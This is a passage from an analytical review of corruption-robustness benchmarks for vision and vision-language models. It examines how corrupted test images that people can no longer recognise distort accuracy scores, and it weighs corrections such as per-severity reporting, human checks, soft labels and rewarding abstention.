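It is unclear how much of the measured loss comes from vanished objects. Four versions of Faster R-CNN with different image-encoding networks each lost about 18 points on COCO, and so did the much stronger Hybrid Task Cascade. Such a uniform loss could arise if the same objects had become invisible to every detector, but also if the detectors shared a weakness. Some of the missed objects must still have been detectable, because training on repainted images substantially improved the scores on corruptions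 that were not part of the training. (AegisBench's retrained detectors likewise found some people in the dark that they had all missed before.)

Michaelis and colleagues remark that the objects in one of their snowy example pictures remain clearly visible to humans. That is fair for the large animal in that picture, but the example does not show that a distant cyclist on a Cityscapes street would also be visible.

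### Boxes in the wrong place

A corruption can also leave an object visible but move it away from its box. ImageNet-C's elastic transformation stretches and shears the picture, and zoom blur averages it with enlarged copies of itself. If the largest copy is 10% bigger, an object 300 pixels from the centre smears 30 pixels outwards. The detection benchmark keeps the original boxes in both cases.

Suppose an object w pixels wide moves sideways by s pixels, and a detector draws a perfect box around its new position. The IoU with the old box is

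IoU = (w − s) / (w + s)

| Width of the object | IoU after a 10-pixel shift | Thresholds passed, out of ten from 50% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 pixels | 90% | 9 |
| 100 pixels | 82% | 7 |
| 40 pixels | 60% | 3 |
| 20 pixels | 33% | 0 |

The detector is right in every row, yet it gets no credit for the smallest object. The labelled boxes may also be least accurate at severity levels 1 and 2, which are supposed to be the mildest. On ImageNet-sized images, the elastic transformation moves its anchor points several times as far at those two levels as at level 3 and above, and the boxes would be affected this way if the detection version keeps the same pattern.

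This problem is easy to fix when the change is purely geometric. The program that moves the pixels has a record of where each one went, so it can move the annotations the same way.

### Adjusting the annotations

In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) make such adjustments for crowd counting, where the annotation is a point on each person's head and the correct answer is the number of points. They apply 23 corruptions at three severity levels to 2,432 test images from four datasets, and test 26 counting models.

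Sixteen of the corruptions keep all the points. The other seven crop, warp or partly cover the picture, so the program adjusts the points and removes the points for heads that are no longer visible. The table shows how many heads these seven remove across settings.

| Corruption | Median share of heads removed | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower field of view | 25.1% | 80.3% |
| Objects in the foreground | 16.2% | 30.7% |
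| Added objects | 11.9% | 21.5% |
| Lost video data | 11.9% | 26.3% |
| Added human-like figures | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| Dirt or drops on the lens | 2.8% | 5.0% |
| Changed viewpoint | 1.1% | 1.5% |

With the original annotations, a benchmark would therefore have counted up to four fifths of a crowd as missed although those people were no longer in the picture. Hasan and Peng also rescale the mean absolute error, the average difference between the predicted and the correct count, because smaller crowds tend to produce smaller errors:

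adjusted error = error on the visible heads / (1 − share of heads removed)

If a crop reduces a crowd from 400 to 300 people and a model counts 285, its error is 15, or 5% of the people left. Dividing that error by 0.75, the share of people left, gives an adjusted error of 20, which is 5% of the original crowd. Scoring against the old count of 400 would give an error of 115. It can also make a wrong count look accurate. A model that counted 390 people in the cropped picture would have an error of only 10, despite overcounting by 90.

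The method accounts for heads that are cropped out or hidden by an object, but it assumes that none disappear through blur, haze or darkness. Blur, haze and darkness are among the sixteen corruptions that keep every annotated point, and some of those sixteen do the most damage. Far-field defocus, which blurs the distant part of the scene, may make a head at the back of a stadium as uncountable as one behind a pole. It raises the counting error by 99% on average and by 182% at the highest level.

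Hasan and Peng reduced this risk in two ways. They reviewed corrupted training images to check that visible evidence still supported the annotations, and they set the strength of six corruptions relative to the typical distance between neighbouring heads in each picture. At the highest level, the blur in far-field defocus is 15% of that distance, or about 2.6 pixels in a typical picture from one dataset and 5.2 pixels in another. This is a better basis for preserving labels than a fixed number of pixels, because the same blur does more harm to small heads. But each picture has a single reference distance, even though the heads at the back are smaller and closer together than the rest.

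For the four models that mark each person's position, corruption reduced the share of annotated heads they found by 5.2 percentage points on average, while the share of their marks that were correct fell by only 1.3 points. Corruption therefore mostly causes models to miss people rather than mark people who aren't there. This could happen because corruption makes some heads invisible or because the models fail to detect heads that are still visible.

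### Segmentation and the pixels nobody can identify

A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel. The usual score is mean intersection over union (IoU), which divides the overlap between the predicted and annotated regions for each class by their union, then averages over all classes. The pole class therefore counts as much as the road class. If a model draws a four-pixel-wide pole one pixel too wide on each side, its IoU is 4/6, or 67%. The same mistake along a road 600 pixels wide leaves an IoU above 99%. Blur makes the exact position of these edges uncertain, even where the objects remain visible.

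Kamann and Rother brought the ImageNet-C approach to segmentation in *Benchmarking the robustness of semantic segmentation models with respect to common corruptions* (2021), which Hasan and Peng cite among the established corruption benchmarks. In segmentation, the annotation inherited from the clean photograph is a complete map of it, so it includes the exact outlines of objects that fog or noise may have hidden.

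*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) records which parts of a segmentation map people can still confirm. It has 4,006 photographs from drives in Switzerland, divided about equally between fog, night, rain and snow. The bad weather and darkness are real, so there is no clean original to copy the annotation from. The researchers therefore drove each route again in clear daylight and used GPS positions to pair the pictures.

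Professional annotators labelled each photograph in two stages. In the first stage, they looked only at the adverse photograph and labelled the pixels whose class was certain. In the second, they filled gaps and corrected mistakes, and could also consult the daylight photograph and the original video. A pixel is "valid" if its label stayed the same and "invalid" if it changed. Pixels that remained unclear after the second stage have no label and don't count.

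ACDC's first annotation stage tests whether a person can recognise an image region, and its second establishes what was actually in the scene. ImageNet-C combines these two standards in one inherited label. For synthetic corruptions, the clean photograph's annotation can serve as the result of the second stage, so only the first stage, in which someone labels the corrupted copy without seeing the original, still has to be done.

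The standard ACDC score includes the invalid pixels, so a model loses credit for misidentifying something that annotators could not identify from the photograph. The alternative score requires a confidence as well as a class at each pixel, and it rewards high confidence on valid pixels and low confidence on invalid ones.

Suppose a night photograph contains 1,000 pixels of pavement, 800 of them valid and 200 in deep shadow and invalid. Three models label the 800 valid pixels correctly, mistake the other 200 for road, and label nothing else as pavement. They differ only in their confidence. The last column uses a simplified version of the rule, with a single cut-off between confident and doubtful. A pixel earns credit if the model is confident and correct, or if the pixel is invalid and the model is doubtful.

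| Model | Standard IoU | Simplified uncertainty-aware score |
|---|---|---|
| Confident everywhere | 80% | 80% |
| Doubtful only in the shadow | 80% | 100% |
| Doubtful everywhere | 80% | 20% |

The standard score rates the three models equally, although the first would give a car's control system false certainty about the shadow. The uncertainty-aware score distinguishes them, and a model cannot score well by marking everything as uncertain.

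Sakaridis and colleagues told the annotators to be conservative, so some pixels that most people would identify correctly are probably marked invalid. The daylight picture also comes from a different drive. Annotators could use it to confirm the position of a kerb or a pole, but they had only the video for a passing pedestrian. Annotation took an average of 3.3 hours per image, or about 13,000 hours for the whole set.

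### Questions whose answer changes

In visual question answering, whether a transformation preserves the answer depends on the question as well as the picture.

| Question and original answer | Transformation | Correct answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| What colour is the car? Red | conversion to grey | cannot be determined |
| What colour is the car? Red | strong shift in hue | a different colour |
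| Which side is the dog on? Left | mirroring | right |
| What does the sign say? "Exit" | strong blur | cannot be determined |
| How many people are there? Five | a square over the centre | possibly fewer, or uncertain |
| Is this a street? Yes | any of these | usually still yes |

Mirroring is the clearest case of a changed answer. If a dog is on the left in the original photograph, it is on the right in the mirrored copy, so a model that gives the dog's position correctly contradicts the answer inherited from the original.

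*VLM-RobustBench* (March 2026) includes all of these kinds of transformation. It has 42 transformations at three severity levels each and seven more without levels, such as mirroring and conversion to grey, for 133 altered conditions. It tests eleven openly available vision-language models from four families on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The 869 questions from MMBench depend heavily on the picture, while the 532 from MMMU-Pro require more subject knowledge and reasoning. The questions and correct options stay the same in every condition.

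Multiple-choice questions are often answerable without the picture, because the wording and general knowledge rule out some options. The benchmark therefore includes a no-image baseline, which is a model's accuracy when the image is withheld, and uses it to define two measures:

visual gain = clean accuracy − accuracy without the image

relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − accuracy on altered images) / visual gain

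Qwen3-VL-30B, for example, answers 90.7% of the MMBench questions correctly with clean images and 43.0% without any image, so its visual gain is 47.7 points. Strong upsampling, which enlarges the image by interpolation, lowers its accuracy by 29.4 points. The relative corruption error is the share of the visual gain that the model loses, which is 29.4 / 47.7, or 62%.

The baseline matters for label preservation because a model can answer correctly even when the image no longer contains the answer. This model might get about 43% right even if every picture were black. The average visual gain over nine models is 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so a stable score on MMMU-Pro is weak evidence that a transformation preserved the answers.

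If a transformation removes the answer from every image, a model that falls back on the question's wording should have a relative corruption error near 100%. If the transformation reverses the answers, the error can be much higher. Suppose a model answers 95% of left-or-right questions correctly with the original images and 50% without images. If it describes the new positions equally well after mirroring, it matches only 5% of the old answers. Its relative corruption error is then 90 / 45, or 200%, although its perception has not deteriorated.

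Some of the benchmark's reported failures may arise in this way. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Transformation | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Mirroring | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Conversion to grey | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.2 | 0.0 |

Flipping a picture vertically swaps "above" and "below", and inverting its colors turns a white cat black, so either change can make the original answer wrong. *VLM-RobustBench* describes both as trivial changes with large consequences, and interprets the effect of vertical flips as a sign that models strongly expect upright pictures. That may be true of many questions, but the paper reports no check of whether the original answers still hold.

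Mirroring turned a correct answer into a wrong one for 9.0% of the MMBench questions on average, or about 78 questions per model. It would be easy to count how many of these ask about left and right. If about 60 do, they could account for the whole net fall of 6.9 points.

Upsampling provides better evidence of real weaknesses. It causes the largest drop in score for every model on MMBench, up to 33.9 points. If it only enlarges the image, it removes hardly any information, so the answers should still be recoverable. Part of the drop may come from how the models' software resizes or divides large images, but that would still be a failure of the system rather than the image losing the information needed to answer.

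### Severity and difficulty

The main finding of *VLM-RobustBench* is that a corruption's severity poorly predicts how much it lowers accuracy. On MMBench, the mildest glass blur reduces accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while strong darkening reduces it by only 1.6. Glass blur even becomes less harmful as its severity increases. For the Qwen3-VL models, accuracy falls by 7.0 points at the low setting, 5.6 at the middle and 4.1 at the high.

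This reversal suggests that most of the failures at the low level do not occur because the image lost the answer. If models can answer a question from the more strongly blurred version, the milder version probably contained the answer too. This isn't certain, because the stronger version may not be a further distortion of the milder one.

The benchmark also counts how often the drop in accuracy fails to grow steadily over the three severity levels. This happens for 30% of the combinations of model and transformation on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. These percentages overstate the mismatch between severity and difficulty, because most transformations at the lowest level change accuracy by no more than one percentage point, so a single question can reverse the order of two levels. If severity had no effect, three different values would break the expected order 83% of the time (five of the six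 possible orders). MMMU-Pro's 56% is below that, so severity and difficulty are still somewhat related there. On MMBench the relationship is fairly strong, with an average rank correlation of 0.71.

Relative corruption errors above 100%, which the paper calls "truly adversarial", need similar caution. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B loses 7.4 points under the strongest elastic transformation, 0.3 more than its visual gain of 7.1. That difference is one or two questions.

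### When corruption seems to help

Sui and colleagues, whose benchmark is called Bench-C, report that mild corruption can even raise a model's accuracy. They started from 4,000 multiple-choice questions and used three small models to find those whose answers vary under corruption. For each corruption, they measured the variation over the five severity levels as

variation = K / (K − 1) × (1 − sum of squared answer shares)

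where K is the number of options. If a model answers A, A, B, C and A to a question with four options, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the variation is 0.75. Five identical answers give 0. After a further selection for variety of content, 849 questions remained. With 19 corruptions at five levels, they give 80,655 corrupted test items.

This selection favours maps, charts and web pages, where the answer may depend on a few small letters. It probably also favours questions whose answer has disappeared, since a model that can no longer read a label has to guess and may guess differently each time. Selecting difficult images for ImageNet-D raises a similar problem. Sui and colleagues state that Bench-C is a tool for diagnosing failures, not for estimating how common they are.

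All 13 models tested did worse on average under corruption, by between 4.0 and 11.5 points, so any gains are confined to particular conditions. *VLM-RobustBench* also reports a few gains, but they are below half a point, and it suggests they may be noise.

Over all models and conditions in Bench-C, 12.0% of answers went from right to wrong under corruption and 4.8% went from wrong to right. The models' average consistency implies that about another 6.9% went from one wrong option to another. When models changed a wrong answer, they therefore chose the right one about 41% of the time, compared with 33% for a random switch on a four-option question. Most of the corrections could thus be luck, which supports Sui and colleagues' view that they reflect unstable predictions more than better perception.

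The Robustness Alignment Score is based mainly on the gap between a model's confidence in its chosen answer and the correctness of that answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The score is negative when corruption widens this gap. It includes an extra penalty if the model becomes more certain while the gap widens, or less certain while it narrows.

Suppose a model reads a number plate correctly with 90% confidence, so the gap is 0.1. Blur then makes the plate unreadable. If the model picks a wrong option with 90% confidence, the gap grows to 0.9 and the score is −0.8. If it picks the same option with only 30% confidence, the gap is 0.3 and the score is −0.2. This improves on accuracy, which scores both responses the same. But the less confident response still loses points, even though the image no longer contains the answer.

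### "Unanswerable" as the right answer

When an image no longer shows the answer to a question, the best response is to say so. An ImageNet classifier can't do this, but a vision-language model can write "the plate is too blurred to read". Many tests don't allow such a response. The standard instruction in *VLM-RobustBench* is to respond with only the letter of an option, which forces the model to guess, much like the forced-choice tests with people.

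The VizWiz dataset shows that such questions arise in ordinary use. It consists of photographs that blind people took with their phones and the questions they asked about them, such as what a package contains. The photographers could not check their pictures, which may be blurred, badly lit or aimed past the object. Crowd workers answered the questions from these photographs and could mark a question as unanswerable. A model that confidently names the wrong medicine is much more dangerous to the person asking than one that requests another photograph.

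Accepting "unanswerable" as a correct answer can change how models compare. Suppose a test consists of reading 100 number plates, and blur has made 60 of them unreadable. One model reads the other 40 correctly and gives wrong answers for the 60. A second also reads the 40 correctly but answers "unanswerable" for the 60. A third answers "unanswerable" for all 100.

| Model | Accuracy with inherited answers | Accuracy with "unanswerable" for the 60 lost plates |
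|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 40% | 40% |
| Declines only when necessary | 40% | 100% |
| Always declines | 0% | 60% |

A single accuracy figure isn't enough, because the third model scores 60% without reading any of the readable plates. Researchers would also need to report the share of readable plates that each model reads and the share of unreadable plates for which it declines to answer.

Deciding which questions are unanswerable is harder than this example suggests, because one person may read a plate that another cannot, and a model may recover letters that no person can make out. If a strict answer key lists the plate as unreadable, a model that gives the correct number would be marked wrong. The clean photograph shows whether the number is right, but not whether the model read it or guessed. Corruption benchmarks have a clean version of each picture, which VizWiz lacks, but they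 would still need people to try the questions on the corrupted copies.

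## How do unrecognisable items distort robustness claims, and what corrects this?

If blur has erased 40 of 100 number plates, a model's accuracy on all 100 is a poor guide to how well it reads the other 60. The same problem affects any robustness score that mixes images people can recognise with images they can't. Let r be the share of recognisable images, a the model's accuracy on them and g its accuracy on the rest. Then

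measured accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × g

The table gives an invented example with r = 0.6.

| | Recognisable images | Unrecognisable images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 5% | 50% |
| Model B | 75% | 20% | 53% |

Model B has the higher score, although model A does better on the images that people can recognise. With 1,000 classes, B's 20% is far above chance, so B must be using some information in the images. It may be picking up traces of the object that people miss, as the network fine-tuned on LAION-C's distortions probably did in part, or it may be guessing from the background. Whether it is wrong to rank B first depends on the purpose of the test. A is the better choice for someone who wants a model that can recognise the images people can.

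The mixture also affects how to interpret a loss of accuracy. Suppose A scored 85% on both groups before corruption. Its overall accuracy has fallen by 35 points, but the recognisable images account for only 0.6 × 5 = 3 of those points. The other 32 come from images that people can't recognise either.

The 3-point figure is correct only if both groups were equally easy before corruption. Photographs that stay recognisable after corruption probably tend to show large, clear objects. If A's clean accuracy was 95% on those and 70% on the rest, its overall clean accuracy was still 85%, but the recognisable images now account for 0.6 × 15, or 9 points, of the drop.

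Knowing r, the fraction of images that people can recognise, is not enough to correct a score. If r is 0.6 and measured accuracy is 50%, the model's accuracy on recognisable images, a, could be as low as 17% (if it got every unrecognisable image right) or as high as 83% (if it got none right). To narrow the range, researchers need to find out which images people recognise, or have good reason to think the model only guesses on the others.

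A falling accuracy curve can mislead in the same way. Suppose the share of recognisable images falls from 100% at severity 1 to 96%, 88%, 80% and 60% at severities 2 to 5, while A's accuracy stays at 80% on recognisable images and 5% on the rest. Its measured accuracy then falls from 80% to 77%, 71%, 65% and 50%. The model appears to become more fragile as the corruption grows, but its accuracy on recognisable images never changes.

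### The effect on corruption error

ImageNet-C's corruption error divides a model's error rate by AlexNet's. Suppose a model misclassifies 20% of the recognisable images, AlexNet misclassifies 60% of them, and both fail on every unrecognisable one. If people can recognise all the images, the corruption error is 20/60, or 33%. If people can recognise only 60% of the images, the model's error rate becomes 0.6 × 20 + 40 = 52% and AlexNet's becomes 0.6 × 60 + 40 = 76%, so the corruption error rises to 68%. The table adds a weaker model for comparison.

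| Error on recognisable images | Corruption error at r = 1 | Corruption error at r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 68% |
| 30% | 50% | 76% |
| Difference | 17 points | 8 points |

The gap between the two models shrinks by more than half, although neither model has changed. This is partly because each model's errors are divided by AlexNet's, which the unrecognisable images also increase. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline would do, even one that gets every image wrong, which would mean reporting plain average errors. With that baseline, the gap would shrink only from 10 points to 6.

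The distortion is smaller if only the highest level contains unrecognisable images. With r = 0.6 at severity 5 and r = 1 at the other four levels, the first model's corruption error is 42%.

Unrecognisable images also distort relative corruption error, which counts only the errors that corruption adds. An image that becomes unrecognisable can add an error only for a model that classified the clean version correctly, so these images add more errors for more accurate models. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's added error was 104% of AlexNet's. Suppose that 10% of the noisy images were unrecognisable, that both networks failed on all of them, and that the rest had the same clean error rates as the full set. On the rest, noise would then have added about 43.8 percentage points of error for both networks, a ratio of 100%. If 20% were unrecognisable, the ratio would be 94%. The conclusion that robustness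 had barely improved would still roughly hold, but the apparent slight decline would disappear.

### A human check at the highest severity

*SnapBench* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare check of how many strongly corrupted test images people can still identify. The benchmark imitates a phone user who photographs something and asks a short question, such as "What kind of fish is this?" A model must find a matching item in a gallery of 9,085 captioned pictures. The 1,145 queries average 4.8 correct matches each. The score, recall@1, is the share of queries for which the model ranks a correct match first. The benchmark applies fifteen image corruptions at three severity levels without changing the correct matches.

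Before corrupting the images, the researchers selected photographs with a clearly identifiable main subject. They then had people mark whether the target was still identifiable in 750 images at severity 3, about 50 per corruption.

| Corruptions at severity 3 | Target identifiable | Reported share of the fall in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic, watermark, low light, downscaling, cropping | 10% | 89% |
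| Compression, motion blur, rotation | 95% | 6% |

According to the paper's text, images whose target people could not identify account for 89% of the drop for the five corruptions alone. The column heading mentions only the severity 3 drop, so the figure is easy to misread as a share of the combined drop for all fifteen corruptions.

The paper's averages support the text. Averaged over the 16 models, the fifteen drops in recall add up to about 167 points. Cropping and downscaling contribute 33, and the four kinds of overlay, including mosaic and watermark, contribute 44. Low light can contribute at most 63, because average recall on clean images is 63.2%. Cropping, downscaling, mosaic, watermark and low light therefore account for at most about 84% of the total, unless the other two overlays improved recall.

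Even read correctly, the 89% figure is weak evidence that missing targets caused the drop. If the 90% of images without an identifiable target account for 89% of the drop, the average drop was about the same whether or not the target was identifiable. Chen and colleagues do not explain the calculation. They may have weighted each corruption's drop by its share of unidentifiable images, in which case the figure mostly repeats the human result.

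They describe the loss of the target as a limit that "no model, however robust, could overcome". Their scores contradict this for cropping and downscaling, where the strongest model, Ops-MM-7B, has a recall of 71.0% at severity 3, compared with 79.1% on clean images. People could identify the target in at most about 25% of the cropped and downscaled images, even if they could identify none under the other three corruptions. If the checked sample was representative, Ops-MM-7B must have found a correct match for at least (71 − 25) / 75, or 61%, of the images whose target people couldn't identify.

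The model's recall is 24.4% when it is given only the question, so the question alone cannot explain this result. The corrupted pictures must still have contained useful information. The model may have used it without recognising the object, since the colours of a tiny picture could be enough to pick out a similar one in the gallery. Still, a query can be answerable even when people cannot identify its target.

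People could identify almost every target under compression, motion blur and rotation, so nearly all the lost recall reflects weaknesses in the models.

Chen and colleagues also suggest that the shape of a model's decline can distinguish the two situations. A steady decline would indicate a weakness in the model, and a sudden drop at the highest level would indicate lost information. This is a useful clue, but the human results cover only eight of the fifteen corruptions and omit defocus and low resolution, two of the seven that the paper classes as sudden. The paper also doesn't report how many people judged each image or how often they agreed. Models can fail suddenly on readable images too, so a sudden drop is a reason to check the images but doesn't prove that they have lost their labels.

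The paper argues that its main findings are safe because they use severities 1 and 2 or averages over all three levels. But averaging offers little protection, because severity 3 accounts for 71% of the average drop in recall. Recall falls by 0.8 points at severity 1, 3.8 at severity 2 and 11.2 at severity 3.

### Results at severity 5 alone

Evaluations of test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts to unlabelled test images as they arrive, rely especially heavily on the highest corruption severity, level 5. *WISE-ATTA* is one of several papers from September 2026 that use it. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C and repeats the standard sequence of images 20 times to test long-term stability. *Distilling Image Prototypes for Guided Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also reports corruption results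 at severity 5.

The convention makes new results comparable with old ones, and severe corruption leaves the most room for adaptation to help. But the convention hides how a method behaves on milder images. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested three adaptation methods on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. The table shows the results for TENT, which adjusts a small part of the network to make its predictions more confident.

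| Severity | Accuracy without adaptation | Accuracy with TENT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.9% | 4.0 points |
| 2 | 81.3% | 89.1% | 7.8 points |
| 3 | 74.9% | 87.6% | 12.6 points |
| 4 | 67.6% | 84.8% | 17.2 points |
| 5 | 56.5% | 81.4% | 24.9 points |

The gain at severity 5 is almost twice the average of 13.3 points. Each of the three methods also reduced accuracy in six or seven conditions, all at severities 1 to 3. In these conditions, such as slight fog or a small change in brightness, the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate. Reporting only severity 5 would leave out these losses in accuracy.

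Lost labels are a smaller concern in this experiment, because TENT's 81.4% accuracy shows that most labels at severity 5 are recoverable. The same can't be assumed of ImageNet-C, which has 100 times as many classes and, at least for Gaussian noise, much stronger settings. If some of its severity 5 images contain no information about the class, adaptation cannot help with them, which lowers the measured gain. For example, if 60% of the images are recognisable (r = 0.6), a method that adds 10 points on those and nothing on the rest would show a gain of 6. Results at severity 5 can therefore understate how much adaptation helps on recognisable images, even though they can also overstate how much it helps with ordinary degradation.

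*SwordBench* takes the opposite approach and leaves severity 5 out. This matters for one of its measures in particular. The benchmark tries to remove the effect of a corruption by editing a model's internal representation of the image, and then calculates

steering disparity = (clean accuracy − accuracy after editing) / (clean accuracy − accuracy before editing)

A disparity of 0 means that editing restored all the lost accuracy, and 1 means that it restored none. But editing cannot restore information that the image has lost. In the example with 85% clean accuracy on both groups, suppose that editing restores model A to 85% on the recognisable images and leaves it at 5% on the others. Overall accuracy rises only from 50% to 53%, so the disparity is 32/35, or 0.91. Editing would appear to have failed almost completely, even though it restored all the lost accuracy on the recognisable images.

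For shot noise, *SwordBench* reports values between 0.93 and 1.6 for the model SigLIP. The edits may work badly, or the representation may lack information that the image still contains. Lost labels are also a possible cause, though not the most likely one. The benchmark can't separate these causes without a human check at the levels it keeps.

### Which corrections restore the ranking?

The next table applies some possible corrections to models A and B.

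| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all images | 50% | 53% |
| Accuracy as a share of a 60% human ceiling | 83% | 88% |
| Accuracy on recognisable images only | 80% | 75% |
| Right minus wrong answers, if both decline the unrecognisable images | 36 points | 30 points |

**Reporting results by severity** is the easiest correction, because anyone who has calculated the average already has the separate results. It helps when the unrecognisable images are concentrated at one level. In SnapBench, for example, Chen and colleagues tested a new way of weighting the picture and the question. For cropped and downscaled pictures, it changed the recall of the model Ops-MM-2B by +4.0 points at severity 1, +1.0 at severity 2 and −5.5 at severity 3. The average change is about −0.2, which hides the improvement at the two milder levels.

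Evaluating every level takes more computation than evaluating one, but sampling limits the increase. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses 100,000 images per level, drawn from 19 corruptions. At 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points for the full sample and about 1.4 points for a single corruption. However, each level still mixes recognisable and unrecognisable images.

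A **human ceiling** compares a model's accuracy with people's accuracy under the same corruption, as Shen and colleagues' human-relative scores do. If people score 60%, a model that scores 50% is 10 points below human accuracy, not 50. But the ceiling is the same for every model, so dividing by it cannot change their order. Measuring it also requires a new experiment for each condition.

**Removing unrecognisable images** from the score restores the order because it measures *a* directly, but it is the most laborious correction. Having five people check each of 1,000 images from each of ImageNet-C's 75 conditions would take 375,000 judgements. At five seconds each, which is only enough time for a yes-or-no question with the label shown, that is about 520 hours of work. Asking people to name the class among 1,000, at about a minute per image, would take 6,250 hours.

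Checking fewer images takes less work but gives a less precise estimate. If people can identify the target in 5 of 50 images, the true share could plausibly be between 4% and 21%. This estimate is good enough to flag a condition as suspect but too imprecise to correct a score.

Removing unrecognisable images also changes which photographs the test contains. If only large, central objects remain recognisable at severity 5, accuracy on the remaining images may rise with severity. Researchers must therefore compare a model's corrupted accuracy with its clean accuracy on the same photographs. They also need to select images using people's answers, to avoid the bias of a CLIP-based filter. However, this discards any image that a model can recognise but people can't.

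**Soft labels** replace an image's single class with a probability for each class, which avoids having to choose between keeping and discarding the image. Soft Augmentation similarly lowers the target confidence for heavily cropped training images. If 60% of viewers call a blurred animal a husky and 40% call it a wolf, a model could be scored by the sum of the squared differences between its probabilities and these shares, where lower is better.

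| Model's answer | Top-1 result if the inherited label is "husky" | Squared difference from the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| Husky 100% | right | 0.32 |
| Husky 60%, wolf 40% | right | 0 |
| Wolf 100% | wrong | 0.72 |

Top-1 accuracy scores the first two answers equally, while soft labels give a higher score to the one that reflects viewers' doubt. However, soft labels also penalise a model that correctly recognises the husky from details that people overlook. They also need many viewers per image. With ten viewers, a share of 60% has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, and with fifty it is still about 14.

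**Rewarding abstention** means letting a model decline to answer. A simple rule gives one point for a right answer, none for declining and minus one for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the model's expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses c points, the threshold is c / (1 + c), so a penalty of 3 raises it to 75%.

If A and B answer every time, they score 0 and 6 points per 100 images. If both decline all the unrecognisable images, they score 36 and 30, so A ranks higher. But if B can identify which of its answers on the unrecognisable images are right, it can give those 8 answers and decline the other 32 images, which raises its score to 38. The rule therefore gives credit for using information that people can't see, provided that the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

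Unlike removal or ACDC's uncertainty-aware score, this rule needs no human judgement of each image, because the inherited label is still true of the scene and can be used to mark the answers. However, the result depends on the penalty and on two different abilities, recognising objects and judging one's own chances of being right, so researchers should also report how often each model answers. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers would need a confidence threshold below which they decline to answer, and researchers should choose it using separate images.

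### The case for keeping extreme levels

Despite these problems, one good reason to keep the highest severity in a benchmark is headroom, the room that a test leaves for better models to score higher. Scores on ImageNet-C have already begun to level off, and without severity 5 it would distinguish strong models even less well. But some of this headroom may be illusory. If 40% of the images contain no information about their class, no model can score much above 60%.

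Extreme severity levels also help locate where a model breaks down. Two models may both score 80% at severity 3, while at severity 5 one scores 65% and the other 20%. A benchmark that stopped at severity 3 would miss this difference, although researchers would need to know how well people do at severity 5 to interpret it.

Comparisons between models are also safer than comparisons with people, because all the models see identical images. For two models,

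measured difference = r × (difference on recognisable images) + (1 − r) × (difference on the rest)

If both models only guess on the unrecognisable images, the last term is close to zero. The test then understates the difference but puts the models in the right order. The order can reverse only if the models differ on the unrecognisable images, as A and B do. Papers that only rank adaptation methods can therefore reasonably use severity 5, but they would still need to show that the methods don't differ on the unrecognisable images.

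Degraded photographs are common in practice, too. Chen and colleagues automatically checked 5,000 real uploads to a phone search service and found a problem such as blur or poor light in 58% of them. The checks do not show how many photographs were unrecognisable, but a deployed system will surely receive some unrecognisable ones.

Such images pose a particular risk to a model that adapts during testing, because it may learn from its own wrong guesses. EATA, another method that Guha Majumdar and Saha tested, tries to prevent this by skipping images on which the network's predictions are too uncertain. On CIFAR-10-C, the average difference between their version of EATA and updating only the network's normalisation statistics was 0.09 points. Most of those images were readable, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the filter protects a model from unreadable ones. A test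 of that protection would have to include unreadable images deliberately, and could measure their effect on the model's accuracy on the readable images that follow.
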